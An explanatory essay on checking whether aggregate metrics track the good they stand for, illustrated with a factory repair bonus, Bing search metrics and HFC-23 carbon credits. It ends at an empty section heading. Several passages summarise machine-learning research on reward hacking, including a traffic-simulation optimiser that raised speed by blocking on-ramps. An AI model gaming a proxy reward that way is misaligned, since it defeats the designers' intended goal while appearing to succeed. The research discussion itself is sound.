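# How to test whether a total payoff measure tracks the social good it stands for

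## How a total can rise while the good it stands for falls, and five ways to check

An aggregate payoff metric is a single number that sums or averages payoffs over people, transactions or time, and that somebody uses to judge or reward performance. People adopt it to stand for an outcome, called the intended good. For example, tonnes of pollution avoided stands for less warming, families helped for families being better off, and queries answered for questions being resolved. People use the metric because they usually can't measure the intended good directly, or can't measure it soon enough to act on it.

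A total can rise because each unit delivers more good or because there are more units. More units may be welcome, or they may be a symptom of a problem. Bing users once typed more queries because the search results had become worse, and chemical plants that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas made more of the gas. Judged by the totals alone, both changes would have looked like improvements.

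### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The general worry is about fifty years old, and its best-known statement comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the UK authorities adopted a new approach to managing money. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target, so each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after an oil shock and a property bust, but according to *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog post that reads as Goodhart's own recollection, the breakdown looked worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets.

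Goodhart remarked offhand at a conference in Sydney that an established statistical pattern will usually break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In Radix UK's *Big data*, he says he is better known for that remark than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles. The wording most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

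Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, had much the same idea, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, suggest that he arguably had it first. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The distortion is more worrying than the corruption because it means the underlying activity can get worse, as well as the measurement of it.

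Neither law is a theorem. Goodhart's rested on limited observation, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might fail, adds the fair qualification that some proxies never become harmful and that optimising harder does not always hurt the target. The laws therefore give a reason to check a particular total, but they can't replace the check.

### Notation, and the five checks

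Write N for the activity volume, meaning the number of units the metric sums over, and q for the average payoff per unit. Then the total is

M = N × q

With a subscript 0 for the earlier period and 1 for the later one, the change in the total splits into two pieces:

ΔM = q₀ΔN + N₁Δq

The term q₀ΔN is what the extra volume would have added at the old payoff per unit. The term N₁Δq is the change in payoff per unit, multiplied by the number of units in the later period. This split follows from algebra (write out N₁q₁ − N₀q₀, then add and subtract N₁q₀), so it holds whatever caused the change. An analyst could equally write q₁ΔN + N₀Δq. The volume terms of the two versions differ by ΔN × Δq, the part that comes from volume and payoff per unit changing together. It is sensible to choose one version before looking at the data.

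The intended good appears nowhere in those formulas. For that one needs the impact of the intervention:

Impact = Σᵢ (Yᵢ with the intervention − Yᵢ without it)

Here Yᵢ is the outcome for person i, and the sum covers everyone the intervention affects, including people who never enrolled. Transfers therefore cancel out, because one party's gain equals another's loss. Each person experiences only one of the two outcomes, so we have to estimate the other, which is the counterfactual baseline.

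The five checks are these.

1. Baseline comparison: estimate what would have happened without the intervention, and subtract it.
2. Per-unit rate: divide the metric by a measure of activity volume.
3. Quantity and quality: split the change in the total into q₀ΔN and N₁Δq, and find out why each part moved.
4. Held-out measure: look at a measure of the intended good that nobody has used to reward, select or train anyone.
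5. Adversarial search: hunt deliberately, by hand or with an optimiser, for behaviour that scores high on the metric and fails the intended good.

### A repair scheme that pays for hours saved

Suppose a factory has 100 machines. A fault causes 10 hours of downtime if nobody repairs it. A repairer can cut that to 2 hours, so the factory credits its repair team with 8 hours saved for every fault fixed and pays a bonus based on the total.

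In the first year there are 100 faults, the metric is 800 hours, and actual downtime is 200 hours. Without the scheme, the same faults would have caused 1,000 hours of downtime, so the real benefit is 800 hours and the metric is accurate that year.

In the second year, the repairers realize that fixing more faults earns them bigger bonuses. They cause 200 extra faults by loosening bolts and skipping oiling, then fix all 300. The metric triples to 2,400 hours, but downtime also triples, to 600 hours, so the real benefit falls to 1,000 − 600 = 400 hours.

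| | No scheme | Honest repairs | 200 extra faults | 500 extra faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours credited (M) | none | 800 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Credit per fault (q) | none | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Faults per machine | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total downtime, hours | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Benefit over no scheme, hours | 0 | 800 | 400 | −200 |

The per-unit rate doesn't reveal the problem, because the saving per fault is 8 hours in both the good year and the bad one. If a manager divides by machines instead, credit per machine rises from 8 hours to 24, which makes the bad year look better than the good one.

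Splitting the change gives ΔM = 8 × 200 + 300 × 0 = 1,600, so all of the growth came from a larger number of repairs and none from better repairs. That doesn't prove the repairers did anything wrong, because an ageing factory would produce the same split, but it gives the manager a reason to check the fault count. Faults per machine have risen from 1 to 3. Total downtime, which is the held-out measure because no bonus depends on it, has risen from 200 hours to 600.

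The comparison with no scheme then shows that the benefit was cut in half, and it explains how the metric went wrong. Crediting 8 hours per fault assumes that every fault would have happened anyway and gone unrepaired. On that assumption the 300 faults would have caused a loss of 3,000 hours, and 3,000 − 600 gives the reported 2,400. The metric was always an estimate of impact, but the assumption behind it stopped being true once repairers could make faults.

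An adversarial search could have found this before anyone paid a bonus. The metric is 8N, so it rises with every extra fault. If the repairers have time to cause and fix 500 extra faults, the metric reaches 4,800 hours and downtime reaches 1,200, which is 200 hours more than with no scheme. The scheme breaks even at 500 faults in total. In the year with 300, downtime is still lower than it would be without the scheme, so a manager who checked only that would have kept the scheme going.

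### What each check assumes, and what gets past it

The baseline comparison depends entirely on the figure of 1,000 hours, which the factory never observed. If the repairers were honest and a hot summer caused the 200 extra faults, the records would still show 300 faults, 2,400 hours credited and 600 hours of downtime. But without the scheme the factory would have lost 3,000 hours, so the benefit really would be 2,400. The factory's totals cannot distinguish a benefit of 2,400 hours from one of 400. To do that, the manager needs similar machines outside the scheme, preferably excluded by lottery, and needs to be sure that the repairers cannot tamper with them.

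The result also depends on the baseline used for comparison. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The program trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, a score representing what its designers want. They say that reward hacking has occurred when a policy (a rule for choosing actions) optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than an ordinary "base policy". If the base policy is honest repair, the year with 300 faults already counts as hacking, because downtime was 600 hours rather than 200. If the base policy is to have no scheme, the year counts as hacking only above 500 faults. I would not call either choice wrong, but readers learn very little from "better than baseline" if the report doesn't name the baseline.

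Using the per-unit rate assumes that the people being judged cannot create extra volume themselves. When that is true, the rate is good at detecting rushed work. Suppose the number of faults rises naturally from 100 to 300, and the repairers rush, saving 6 hours on each instead of 8. The total still rises from 800 to 1,800 hours, but the rate drops from 8 to 6. The 1,000-hour increase is 8 × 200 + 300 × (−2), or 1,600 hours from volume less 600 from worse work.

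An average can also hide hasty repairs. Suppose the 8 hours came from 50 minor faults saving 4 hours each and 50 major ones saving 12. The next year, 50 minor faults save 2 hours each and 150 major ones save 10. Repairs of both kinds now save 2 hours less, yet the average is still 8 because more of the faults are major. Statisticians call this kind of effect Simpson's paradox, and the remedy is to split the total by subgroup as well. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, cites education rankings in which areas that did worse in aggregate served every subgroup better. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for vetting quick stand-in metrics in online experiments, applies the same idea to users, treating a metric that tracks the slow outcome well overall but gives the wrong signal in many segments as a possible early sign of Goodhart's law.

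A held-out measure has to track the intended good and stay out of the rewards. Once the factory adds downtime to the bonus formula, somebody will start logging stopped machines as "planned maintenance". Keeping the measure secret helps for a while, but Manheim warns that people gradually infer it from the rewards they receive, so a secret measure works best if evaluators use it once and then change it. Even a measure that stays held out doesn't show what caused a change, since downtime rises in the hot summer as well as in the year of loosened bolts.

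Machine-learning researchers have turned this check into running diagnostics. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies models trained for legal reasoning, computes the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. The paper also tracks a "regret gap", which is the gain in proxy reward minus a scaled gain in true reward. The scaling is set from the first tenth of training, when the method assumes the two rewards move together. If the proxy moved steadily against the true reward from the first step, the scaling would cancel the divergence and the gap would stay at zero, but the correlation would be negative.

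Adversarial search has an exact target, which is a pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if such a pair exists. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks it below. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such pair exists. In the repair scheme, 100 faults and 300 faults are such a pair.

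Skalse and colleagues also proved that, across all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Finding an exploit on paper therefore means less, because one nearly always exists. It is more useful to find out how much harm the exploit does and whether real people or software could reach it. They concede that their definition is conservative, and safe proxies can exist when the policies are restricted to a finite set.

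A search for exploits that finds none is also weak evidence that the measure tracks the good, because it covers only behaviour that the searcher thought of or the simulator allowed. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", a search done with pencil and paper, but admits that people often do it poorly. Optimisers are less limited by what people think to try. In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used, one raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps. Both kinds of search need some independent measure of the intended good to distinguish an exploit from a real improvement.

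### Wrong from the start, or broken by the reward

The repair metric was accurate until the bonus gave people a reason to cause faults, but other metrics are wrong before anybody reacts to them. Suppose that half of the original 100 faults would have cleared by themselves after 2 hours. The factory would then have lost 600 hours without the scheme and loses 200 with it, a benefit of 400 hours. The metric shows 800 because the credit per fault is too high.

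Laidlaw and colleagues make this distinction formally. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and they define hacking as optimisation that breaks that correlation. A score equal to minus the true reward would also do damage if a program maximised it, but it was never a proxy for what its designers wanted. The half-wrong repair metric falls somewhere between these cases, because it overstates the benefit by a factor of two but could still rank months correctly when nobody gamed it.

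Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What’s Measured Is What Matters*, make a similar separation in their study of targets in the English health service. One assumption behind targets is that the measured part can stand for the whole, and this can fail with no gaming at all. Another is that gaming stays rare. When a hospital reports that it has met its target, they argue, the centre cannot tell which of four things has happened:

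- all is well;
- the measured work improved at the expense of work nobody measures;
- staff hit the number in a way that defeats its purpose;
- staff missed the target and manipulated the data.

Their example of meeting a target but missing its purpose came from a voter who confronted Tony Blair during the 2005 election. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, so in many places patients could not book appointments more than 48 hours ahead.

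Manheim and Garrabrant list four ways a metric can fail, and two of them can happen with a good metric that nobody games, as long as somebody selects on it. In the "regressional" case, selecting for high scores also selects for good luck. If skill and luck are independent, normally distributed and equally variable across repair teams, a team that scored 100 hours above average is expected to be only 50 hours above average in skill. In the "extremal" case, selection pushes into a range where the metric's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme values of the goal.

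The remaining two mechanisms need someone to act. In the "causal" case, the person in charge changes the system by intervening in it, as when a teacher drills test technique and scores stop reflecting the skills they once did. In the "adversarial" case, other people respond with aims of their own. The repair scheme is an example, as is the cobra effect, named after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them.

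The right remedy depends on the kind of failure, which can be identified by comparing the metric with an estimate of real benefit before any reward depends on it, and again afterwards. If the two never agreed, the metric needs rebuilding. If they agreed at first and then diverged, the reward is the first thing to examine, and Manheim suggests, among other things, no longer paying for a maximum. The factory could cap the bonus at 100 faults a year, which would end the sabotage, but repairers would then get no bonus for fixing the 101st fault in a hot summer. The comparison requires a measurement from before the bonuses began, which a factory won't have if it starts recording downtime in the same year it starts paying them.

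## Bing: worse search results raised queries and revenue

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tests changes with controlled experiments (also called A/B tests). It randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one and compares the two groups. This gave Bing the reliable baseline that the repair factory lacked, but a total was still misleading.

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing test in which a bug showed one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10%, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. The bug looked like a major success under two of the top long-term goals of Bing's leadership, which were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. People on many projects had incentives to raise these measures.

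People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which added queries. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more relevant compared with the results next to them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while, and then loses its customers to competitors. They point out that if the short-term numbers matched the company's long-term goals, Bing should make its results worse on purpose.

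Two of the five checks would have missed this. Comparing the result with a baseline wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the control group was a good baseline and the bug did cause the extra queries. Dividing by the number of users wouldn't have helped, because both figures were already per user.

Their account of the bug doesn't include the length of the test, the number of users or the effect on how often people came back, so their explanation of the mechanism rests on their close knowledge of the system rather than on a test. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made the results worse.

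### Splitting the query total

Kohavi and colleagues split the total into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends when the user has been inactive for 30 minutes. "Distinct" means that an immediate repeat of the same query within 30 minutes doesn't count again.

A controlled experiment can't measure the effect on users per month, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Bing assumes that a better product will eventually attract more users, but that growth would happen outside the test.

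Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues call this the key metric to increase.

Distinct queries per session should fall, provided people still complete their tasks. Bing would rather count queries per task, but it is hard to tell from the logs where one task ends and another begins.

Here are some invented numbers for a month-long test in which the total rises while sessions per user fall.

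| | Normal results | Broken results |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 9 |
| Queries per session | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total queries | 20,000 | 22,500 |
| Sessions in which the user succeeds | 9,000 | 7,200 |

Queries rise by 12.5% while successful sessions fall by 20%. If we treat sessions as the units, the number of sessions, N, falls from 10,000 to 9,000, and queries per session, q, rises from 2 to 2.5. The volume term is 2 × (−1,000) = −2,000 queries, and the per-unit term is 9,000 × 0.5 = 4,500. Together they give the total increase of 2,500 queries.

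In the repair scheme, all of the growth came from volume, which was the warning sign. Here volume shrank, and all of the growth came from the per-unit term, which people tend to think of as quality. The algebra only locates the growth, so someone who understands searching has to decide whether 2.5 queries per session is better than 2.

The gain in this example would also vanish if about 11% of users left, because the remaining 889 users, making 22.5 queries each, would produce about 20,000. The experiment can't detect users leaving, since it holds the number of users fixed.

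### Why fewer queries per session can be good or bad

Suppose a new design cuts queries per session from 2 to 1.5. The drop could mean that more people find the answer on their first attempt, or that more people give up after it and go to another search engine. Kohavi and colleagues recommend minimizing queries per session subject to the user completing the task, but then Bing needs a way to measure completion.

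A common method is to count a query as successful if the user clicks a result and stays on it for more than 30 seconds. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, give an example where this fails. Somebody who searches for the time in Rome can read it at the top of the page and leave without clicking, which they call "good abandonment". If a team adds more answers that users can read on the results page, its success metric may go down.

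Ratios can also mislead when the denominator changes. *A dirty dozen*, a 2017 paper by Microsoft staff, describes a case in which a team moved a module higher up the MSN homepage. According to a summary of the paper, the module got more clicks and revenue increased, but the share of views that led to a click fell by 40% because many more people saw the module. The paper recommends reporting the numerator and the denominator alongside every ratio. By then, Microsoft had set up automatic alerts that shut down an experiment when a metric moves unexpectedly far in either direction, so a 30% jump in revenue might well stop a test today.

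### Making the product worse on purpose

One way to test a metric is to try it on a change known to be bad. This is a positive control, a test case designed to have a known answer.

*Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports a 47-day experiment with 2.2 million Bing users in early 2011. The treatment group got results from an older, less sophisticated ranking program. Almost every query had at least one different result in the top ten, although many of the most common queries kept the same top three.

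Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day. Sessions per user, the metric meant to reveal the harm, also rose for the first three days. It then declined, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A team that stopped the experiment after three days would have concluded that worse results brought people back more often.

Treated users were active on only 0.3% fewer days, partly because most of them rarely saw a bad result near the top of the page. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 5,000 people in each group who first searched for one of roughly 450 badly affected queries after the third week. Among the treated users in this sample, sessions per user dropped by about 5% within days, and the largest drop was 20%. Their daily queries rose for about a week and then fell below the control group's. This comparison is less reliable than the full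 experiment because people were selected by what they searched for, but the two groups had behaved alike before those searches.

The affected users also changed what they searched for. Navigational queries, such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook, rose from about 40% of their queries to as high as 64% by day 40. They seem to have kept using the search engine for easy searches and stopped trusting it with hard ones. That would reduce queries per session, which someone looking only at that metric could mistake for an improvement.

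Facebook ran a similar test by removing some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that after one month the group was more active than the control group by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years it was less active.

These reversals are probably unusual. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts thought that short-run and long-run effects normally have the same sign, and that published work overrepresents the exceptions because they are more interesting. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. But the experts said reversals are more common when a change affects content quality, as Bing's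 bug did.

### Testing a metric on past experiments

Degrading a product annoys users, so companies also reuse experiments they have already run. Two papers from 2016 describe this approach. In *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*, Deng and Shi (2016) argue that a goal metric needs directionality, so that a rise reliably means something good, and sensitivity, so that it moves when the product changes.

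Dmitriev and Wu describe how Bing kept a collection of over 100 past experiments, each labelled as good or bad for users. The owner of each experiment and a panel of analysts chose the label after reviewing user studies, feedback and other data. They tried not to rely only on existing metrics, because the labels would then have favoured the metrics they wanted to replace. Whether Bing had launched a feature was also a poor guide, because it ran many experiments only to learn something.

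They define binary sensitivity as the share of experiments in which a metric moves by a statistically significant amount. Label agreement is

max(N₊, N₋) / N

where N₊ is the number of significant movements in the same direction as the label, N₋ is the number in the opposite direction, and N is the number of experiments. The maximum is there because for some metrics, such as page loading time, lower is better.

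Dmitriev and Wu found that queries per user, queries per session and the click rate on ads all agreed better with the labels when a decrease was counted as an improvement. When Bing got better for its users, they tended to search less and click on ads at a lower rate. The bug was an extreme example of this pattern, which appeared across the collection.

Dmitriev and Wu found that sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the metrics they compared, which they attributed to how rarely it moves. The formula gives a metric no credit when it doesn't move. Suppose one metric moves in 5 experiments out of 100 and is right every time, while another moves in 90 and is right in 60. They score 0.05 and 0.60, although the second is wrong a third of the time that it moves. Dmitriev and Wu accept this because they found that wrong movements usually had known causes and that the problem showed up in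 other metrics. I think that is reasonable for a team that looks at many metrics together, but risky for one that pays bonuses based on the highest-scoring metric.

### Recent work on choosing a proxy

Many companies have no labels, so they use a "north-star" metric, the outcome they ultimately care about, such as whether customers are still subscribed months later. They then look for a faster proxy whose effects matched the north star's in past experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix compared a new proxy with the old one on 123 past tests and adopted the new one because of the result.

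It is harder than it sounds, because the north star is often very noisy. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, ranked 69 candidate proxies using 262 experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on the north star was real, and the rest was sampling error. For the typical candidate, a few experiments dominated the result so heavily that all 262 provided only about as much information as ten.

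The proxy and the north star also share some errors. If a treatment group happens to contain more keen shoppers, both metrics go up, so the two would be correlated even if none of the tested changes did anything. The usual remedy is to estimate this shared error and subtract it, but Provenzano found that subtracting it made the ranking of proxies worse.

In the paper's example, proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the north star and proxy B has 0.8, so A is better. Shared error adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, which gives observed values of 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error removes the bias but shrinks the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from having few experiments stays the same. The company would need sixteen times as many experiments to pick A as reliably as before.

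This only works if better proxies also have more shared error, as they tended to at Zalando. Clickbait is a plausible exception. People who click more may also buy more, but a change that adds clickbait could raise clicks and lower purchases. The shared error would then make clicks look like a better proxy than they are, so a company should remove that error.

Provenzano also measured how much a proxy's score rises when data from the same customers is used both to make a decision and to measure its payoff. The uncorrected method scored 0.562 with the same customers and 0.249 with different ones.

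A company doesn't have to choose between the proxy and the north star. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, averages the two, using

a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on north star)

with a between 0 and 1. The best value of a is higher for a better proxy and approaches zero as the experiment gets larger, because a large enough experiment can measure the north star directly.

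All of these methods assume that new experiments resemble old ones, but a reward can make them differ. A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues an example. If engagement on day 7 predicted engagement on day 60 in past tests, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 engagement without raising day-60 engagement much. The problem wouldn't show up in the company's archive of past tests, because nobody was doing this when the archive was built. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even if a platform can run only a few.

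### Generative search, where a satisfied user may click nothing

Good abandonment, when somebody gets what they need from the results page without clicking, used to come mostly from clocks and calculators. It is much more common now that language models write answers at the top of the page. In November 2026, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, published Session Success Rate, a metric designed for this, in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*.

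Trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether each query had succeeded. They found that 53.2% of queries without a click succeeded and 6.5% of queries with a click failed. The sample deliberately overrepresented difficult sessions, so these aren't the rates for all searches. The researchers trained models to predict the judgments from behaviour such as scrolling, time on the page and rephrased queries. A session's score is the share of its queries that the model predicts were successful. A failed query followed by a successful one scores 0.5, so the repeated searching that raised Bing's totals during the bug would lower this metric.

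The models are often wrong about queries without a click. Their balanced accuracy on these queries, the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.68, where guessing would give 0.5.

Hwang and colleagues compared the metric with sessions per user in 12 experiments:

| Type of change | Agreed | Inconclusive | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results (7) | 6 | 1 | 0 |
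| Other changes (5) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All (12) | 7 | 4 | 1 |

The evidence is decent for changes to ranking and weak for everything else. The researchers chose experiments in which sessions per user had moved significantly, and such experiments are few and unusual. The comparison also treats sessions per user as correct, so when the two metrics disagree, we can't use it to determine which was wrong.

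Across a separate set of about 4,000 experiments, the new metric moved significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. This sensitivity lets Microsoft run smaller tests and decide sooner. But the comparison counts every significant movement, whether or not it was in the right direction, and nobody labelled the experiments as good or bad for users.

A success rate can also rise as a search engine becomes less useful. In the 2011 experiment, when people stopped trusting the search engine, they brought it easier queries, which succeed more often. The company would need sessions per user to notice the decline. Hwang and colleagues do use the new metric alongside older ones.

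### Whether sessions per user measure the users' good

Sessions per user is a better metric than queries, but it still measures how much people use the product. The argument for using it to measure users' good is that people can easily switch to another search engine, so they presumably come back because they prefer this one. The degradation test supports this argument, since people eventually came back less often when results got worse.

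However, Dmitriev and Wu observe that if a person's need for search is constant, any additional Bing sessions are taken from a competitor. This is a transfer between the two companies. The user gains only the difference in quality between the two search engines, which might be tiny and which sessions per user doesn't measure.

The metric can also move the wrong way. Someone who fails to find an answer in the morning and tries again in the evening adds a second session that a complete answer would have made unnecessary. This might be why sessions rose in the first three days of worse results. A generative answer that also covers the obvious follow-up questions could reduce sessions even though it serves users better. The link between sessions and benefit to users is weaker still in other products. For example, people may keep returning to social media that leaves them worse off.

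Sessions per user measures what is good for the company. It also tracks what is good for users if they can easily switch to a competitor and the test lasts long enough for disappointed users to leave. A more direct way to measure the benefit to users would be to give people a fixed set of questions, randomly assign each person to one version of the search engine, and record how many questions they answer correctly and how long they take. This would miss real-life searches that the questions don't cover, but making people search twice wouldn't improve the score.

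## Carbon credits for destroying a waste gas: plants made more of it

Each carbon credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody would have emitted if the credits didn't exist. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the credits, whereas Bing could compare people who saw the broken results with people who didn't.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, created the Clean Development Mechanism. It let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting emissions and sell them to industrialised countries, which could then emit one extra tonne per credit. This trade leaves global emissions unchanged if the credited cuts are real, but raises them if the cuts never happened.

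Some of the largest projects were at chemical plants that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics. The process also produces HFC-23, a waste gas that the treaty counted as 11,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. Plants usually vent it unless a law or a payment gives them a reason to burn it. According to CDM Watch (2011), a campaign group now called Carbon Market Watch, 19 of these projects had received 288 million credits and expected 476 million by 2012. As of 2010, they had received about half of all the credits issued under the scheme.

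### What a plant gained by making more waste

The CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, a draft of the rules for these projects, gives this formula for a year's credits:

credits = 11,700 × (H − B) − E − L

H is the number of tonnes of HFC-23 the plant destroys. B is the amount the law required it to destroy anyway, which was usually zero. E and L are the emissions from running the incinerator and supplying it with energy, and both are small.

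The board realised that plants might make extra waste to earn credits, so it limited H:

H ≤ w × P

w is a cap on the waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22. The cap was the plant's lowest annual ratio in its last three years of operation up to 2004, or 3% if that was lower. Plants without enough data got a cap of 1.5%. P is eligible production, the lower of this year's HCFC-22 output and the highest annual output in those three years. Plants built later couldn't join.

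A hypothetical plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, all of it eligible, with a cap of 3%. If we ignore the small deductions, its credits depend on its waste ratio as follows.

| Waste ratio | HFC-23 destroyed, tonnes | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 150 | 1,755,000 |
| 3% | 300 | 3,510,000 |
| 4% | 400 | 3,510,000 |

Doubling the ratio from 1.5% to 3% adds 1,755,000 credits. They would have sold for about $12.3 million at the 2011 price of roughly $7 each given in the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001*. Burning the extra gas would have cost about 1 cent per credit, or less than $18,000. The plant would also have lost some product, because HFC-23 forms when HCFC-22 reacts too far. The extra 150 tonnes of waste could have been about 185 tonnes of refrigerant, worth roughly $400,000 at the higher of two Chinese prices reported for 2008. China took 65% of credit revenue in tax,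 so the plant would have kept about $4.3 million before these costs.

The plant burns the extra waste, so none of it reaches the atmosphere. The harm comes when a buyer uses the extra credits to emit 1,755,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the plant would have run at 1.5% without the scheme, only half of the cuts it sold were real.

A plant gains nothing by going above its cap, as the last row shows. But as long as crediting lasts, it loses money by going below the cap, even if engineers find better ways to run the plant.

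### Ratios with and without credits

Some plants used up their eligible production before the year ended. For the rest of the year they earned no credits for destroying HFC-23, whatever their ratio, so those months give some idea of how they would have run without the scheme. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in such periods than when they could earn credits.

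Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a request for stricter rules, draws on about 160 monitoring reports from 17 projects. Two plants had whole monitoring periods without credits. The first, Changshu Haike in China, had ratios of 1.87%, 1.64% and 1.84% from 2002 to 2004. Its ratio was above its 1.64% cap when it could earn credits, but averaged 1.1% from December 2008 to April 2009, when it couldn't. On those figures, about a third of its credits at the cap were for waste it could have avoided making. The other plant, Quimobásicos in Mexico, also ran well below its cap only when it couldn't earn credits.

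Two plants are a small sample, and the ratio also depends on the age of the catalyst and on how hard the plant is running. But the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* reports that Changshu Haike's output was normal during those five months, so a change in output doesn't explain the drop. The evidence from the other plants is less direct. Carbon Market Watch listed eleven that kept their ratios at or just above their caps, although most plants' ratios had varied much more before crediting began.

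The United Nations panel that reviewed the rules largely agreed. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* (November 2010) concluded that ratios rarely fell below the caps and that the specific allegations were correct, but that some plants behaved differently.

The World Bank, which had contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from two of the plants, defended the scheme. It compared credited plants with uncredited ones, which it said had an average ratio of 3.7%. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Ethically Bankrupt*, a hostile reply from another campaign group, points out that nobody had measured this ratio at the plants. Researchers had inferred it from measurements of the atmosphere:

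ratio = (global HFC-23 emissions − emissions reported by industrialised countries) ÷ (developing countries' HCFC-22 production − production at credited plants)

An error in any of the four numbers affects the result. Carbon Market Watch's *REV0186* (2010) used another team's estimate of global emissions and got 2.86%. The calculation also assumed that credited plants released no HFC-23, although some appear to have vented the gas that earned no credits. Comparing the same plant at different times avoids these problems, so the five months at Changshu Haike are better evidence than the 3.7% figure.

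### Why dividing by production worked, and what it missed

Each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits regardless of how the plant ran, just as the repair team earned 8 hours for every fault. Dividing credits by tonnes destroyed would therefore always have given 11,700, and could not show whether a plant was making extra waste. Dividing the waste by HCFC-22 production was useful because customers wanted the HCFC-22. When demand grows, output and waste grow together, but the ratio rises only if the way the plant runs changes.

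But plants could also earn more by making more HCFC-22, up to the limit on eligible production. At a ratio of 3%, each tonne of HCFC-22 brought 351 credits, worth about $2,460 at $7 each, which was more than a tonne of the refrigerant sold for in China in 2008. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tonnes a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. The Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped at the limit, though some may have scheduled their annual maintenance for that time.

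If the invented plant raises its output from 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes and keeps its ratio at 3%, it makes and destroys another 60 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns another 702,000 credits. No one can tell from the unchanged ratio whether the cuts are real, because that depends on who would otherwise have made the extra 2,000 tonnes.

| Who would have made the extra HCFC-22 | Real cut, tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent |
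|---|---|
| A plant that vents its waste, with a ratio of 3% | 702,000 |
| A plant that vents its waste, with a ratio of 1.5% | 351,000 |
| A plant that already burns its waste | 0 |
| Nobody | 0 |

If nobody would have made the HCFC-22 without the credits, the scheme may do additional damage, because HCFC-22 is itself a greenhouse gas and harms the ozone layer when it leaks.

Carbon Market Watch thought uncredited plants probably had lower ratios because they were newer. It also thought credited plants might be taking business from industrialised countries, where most plants already burned their waste. The review panel considered the second effect less likely because most of the trade was between developing countries. The panel couldn't tell whether the credits had created new demand, which would require data on the whole market, not just a plant's own records.

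### A baseline that the plants could influence

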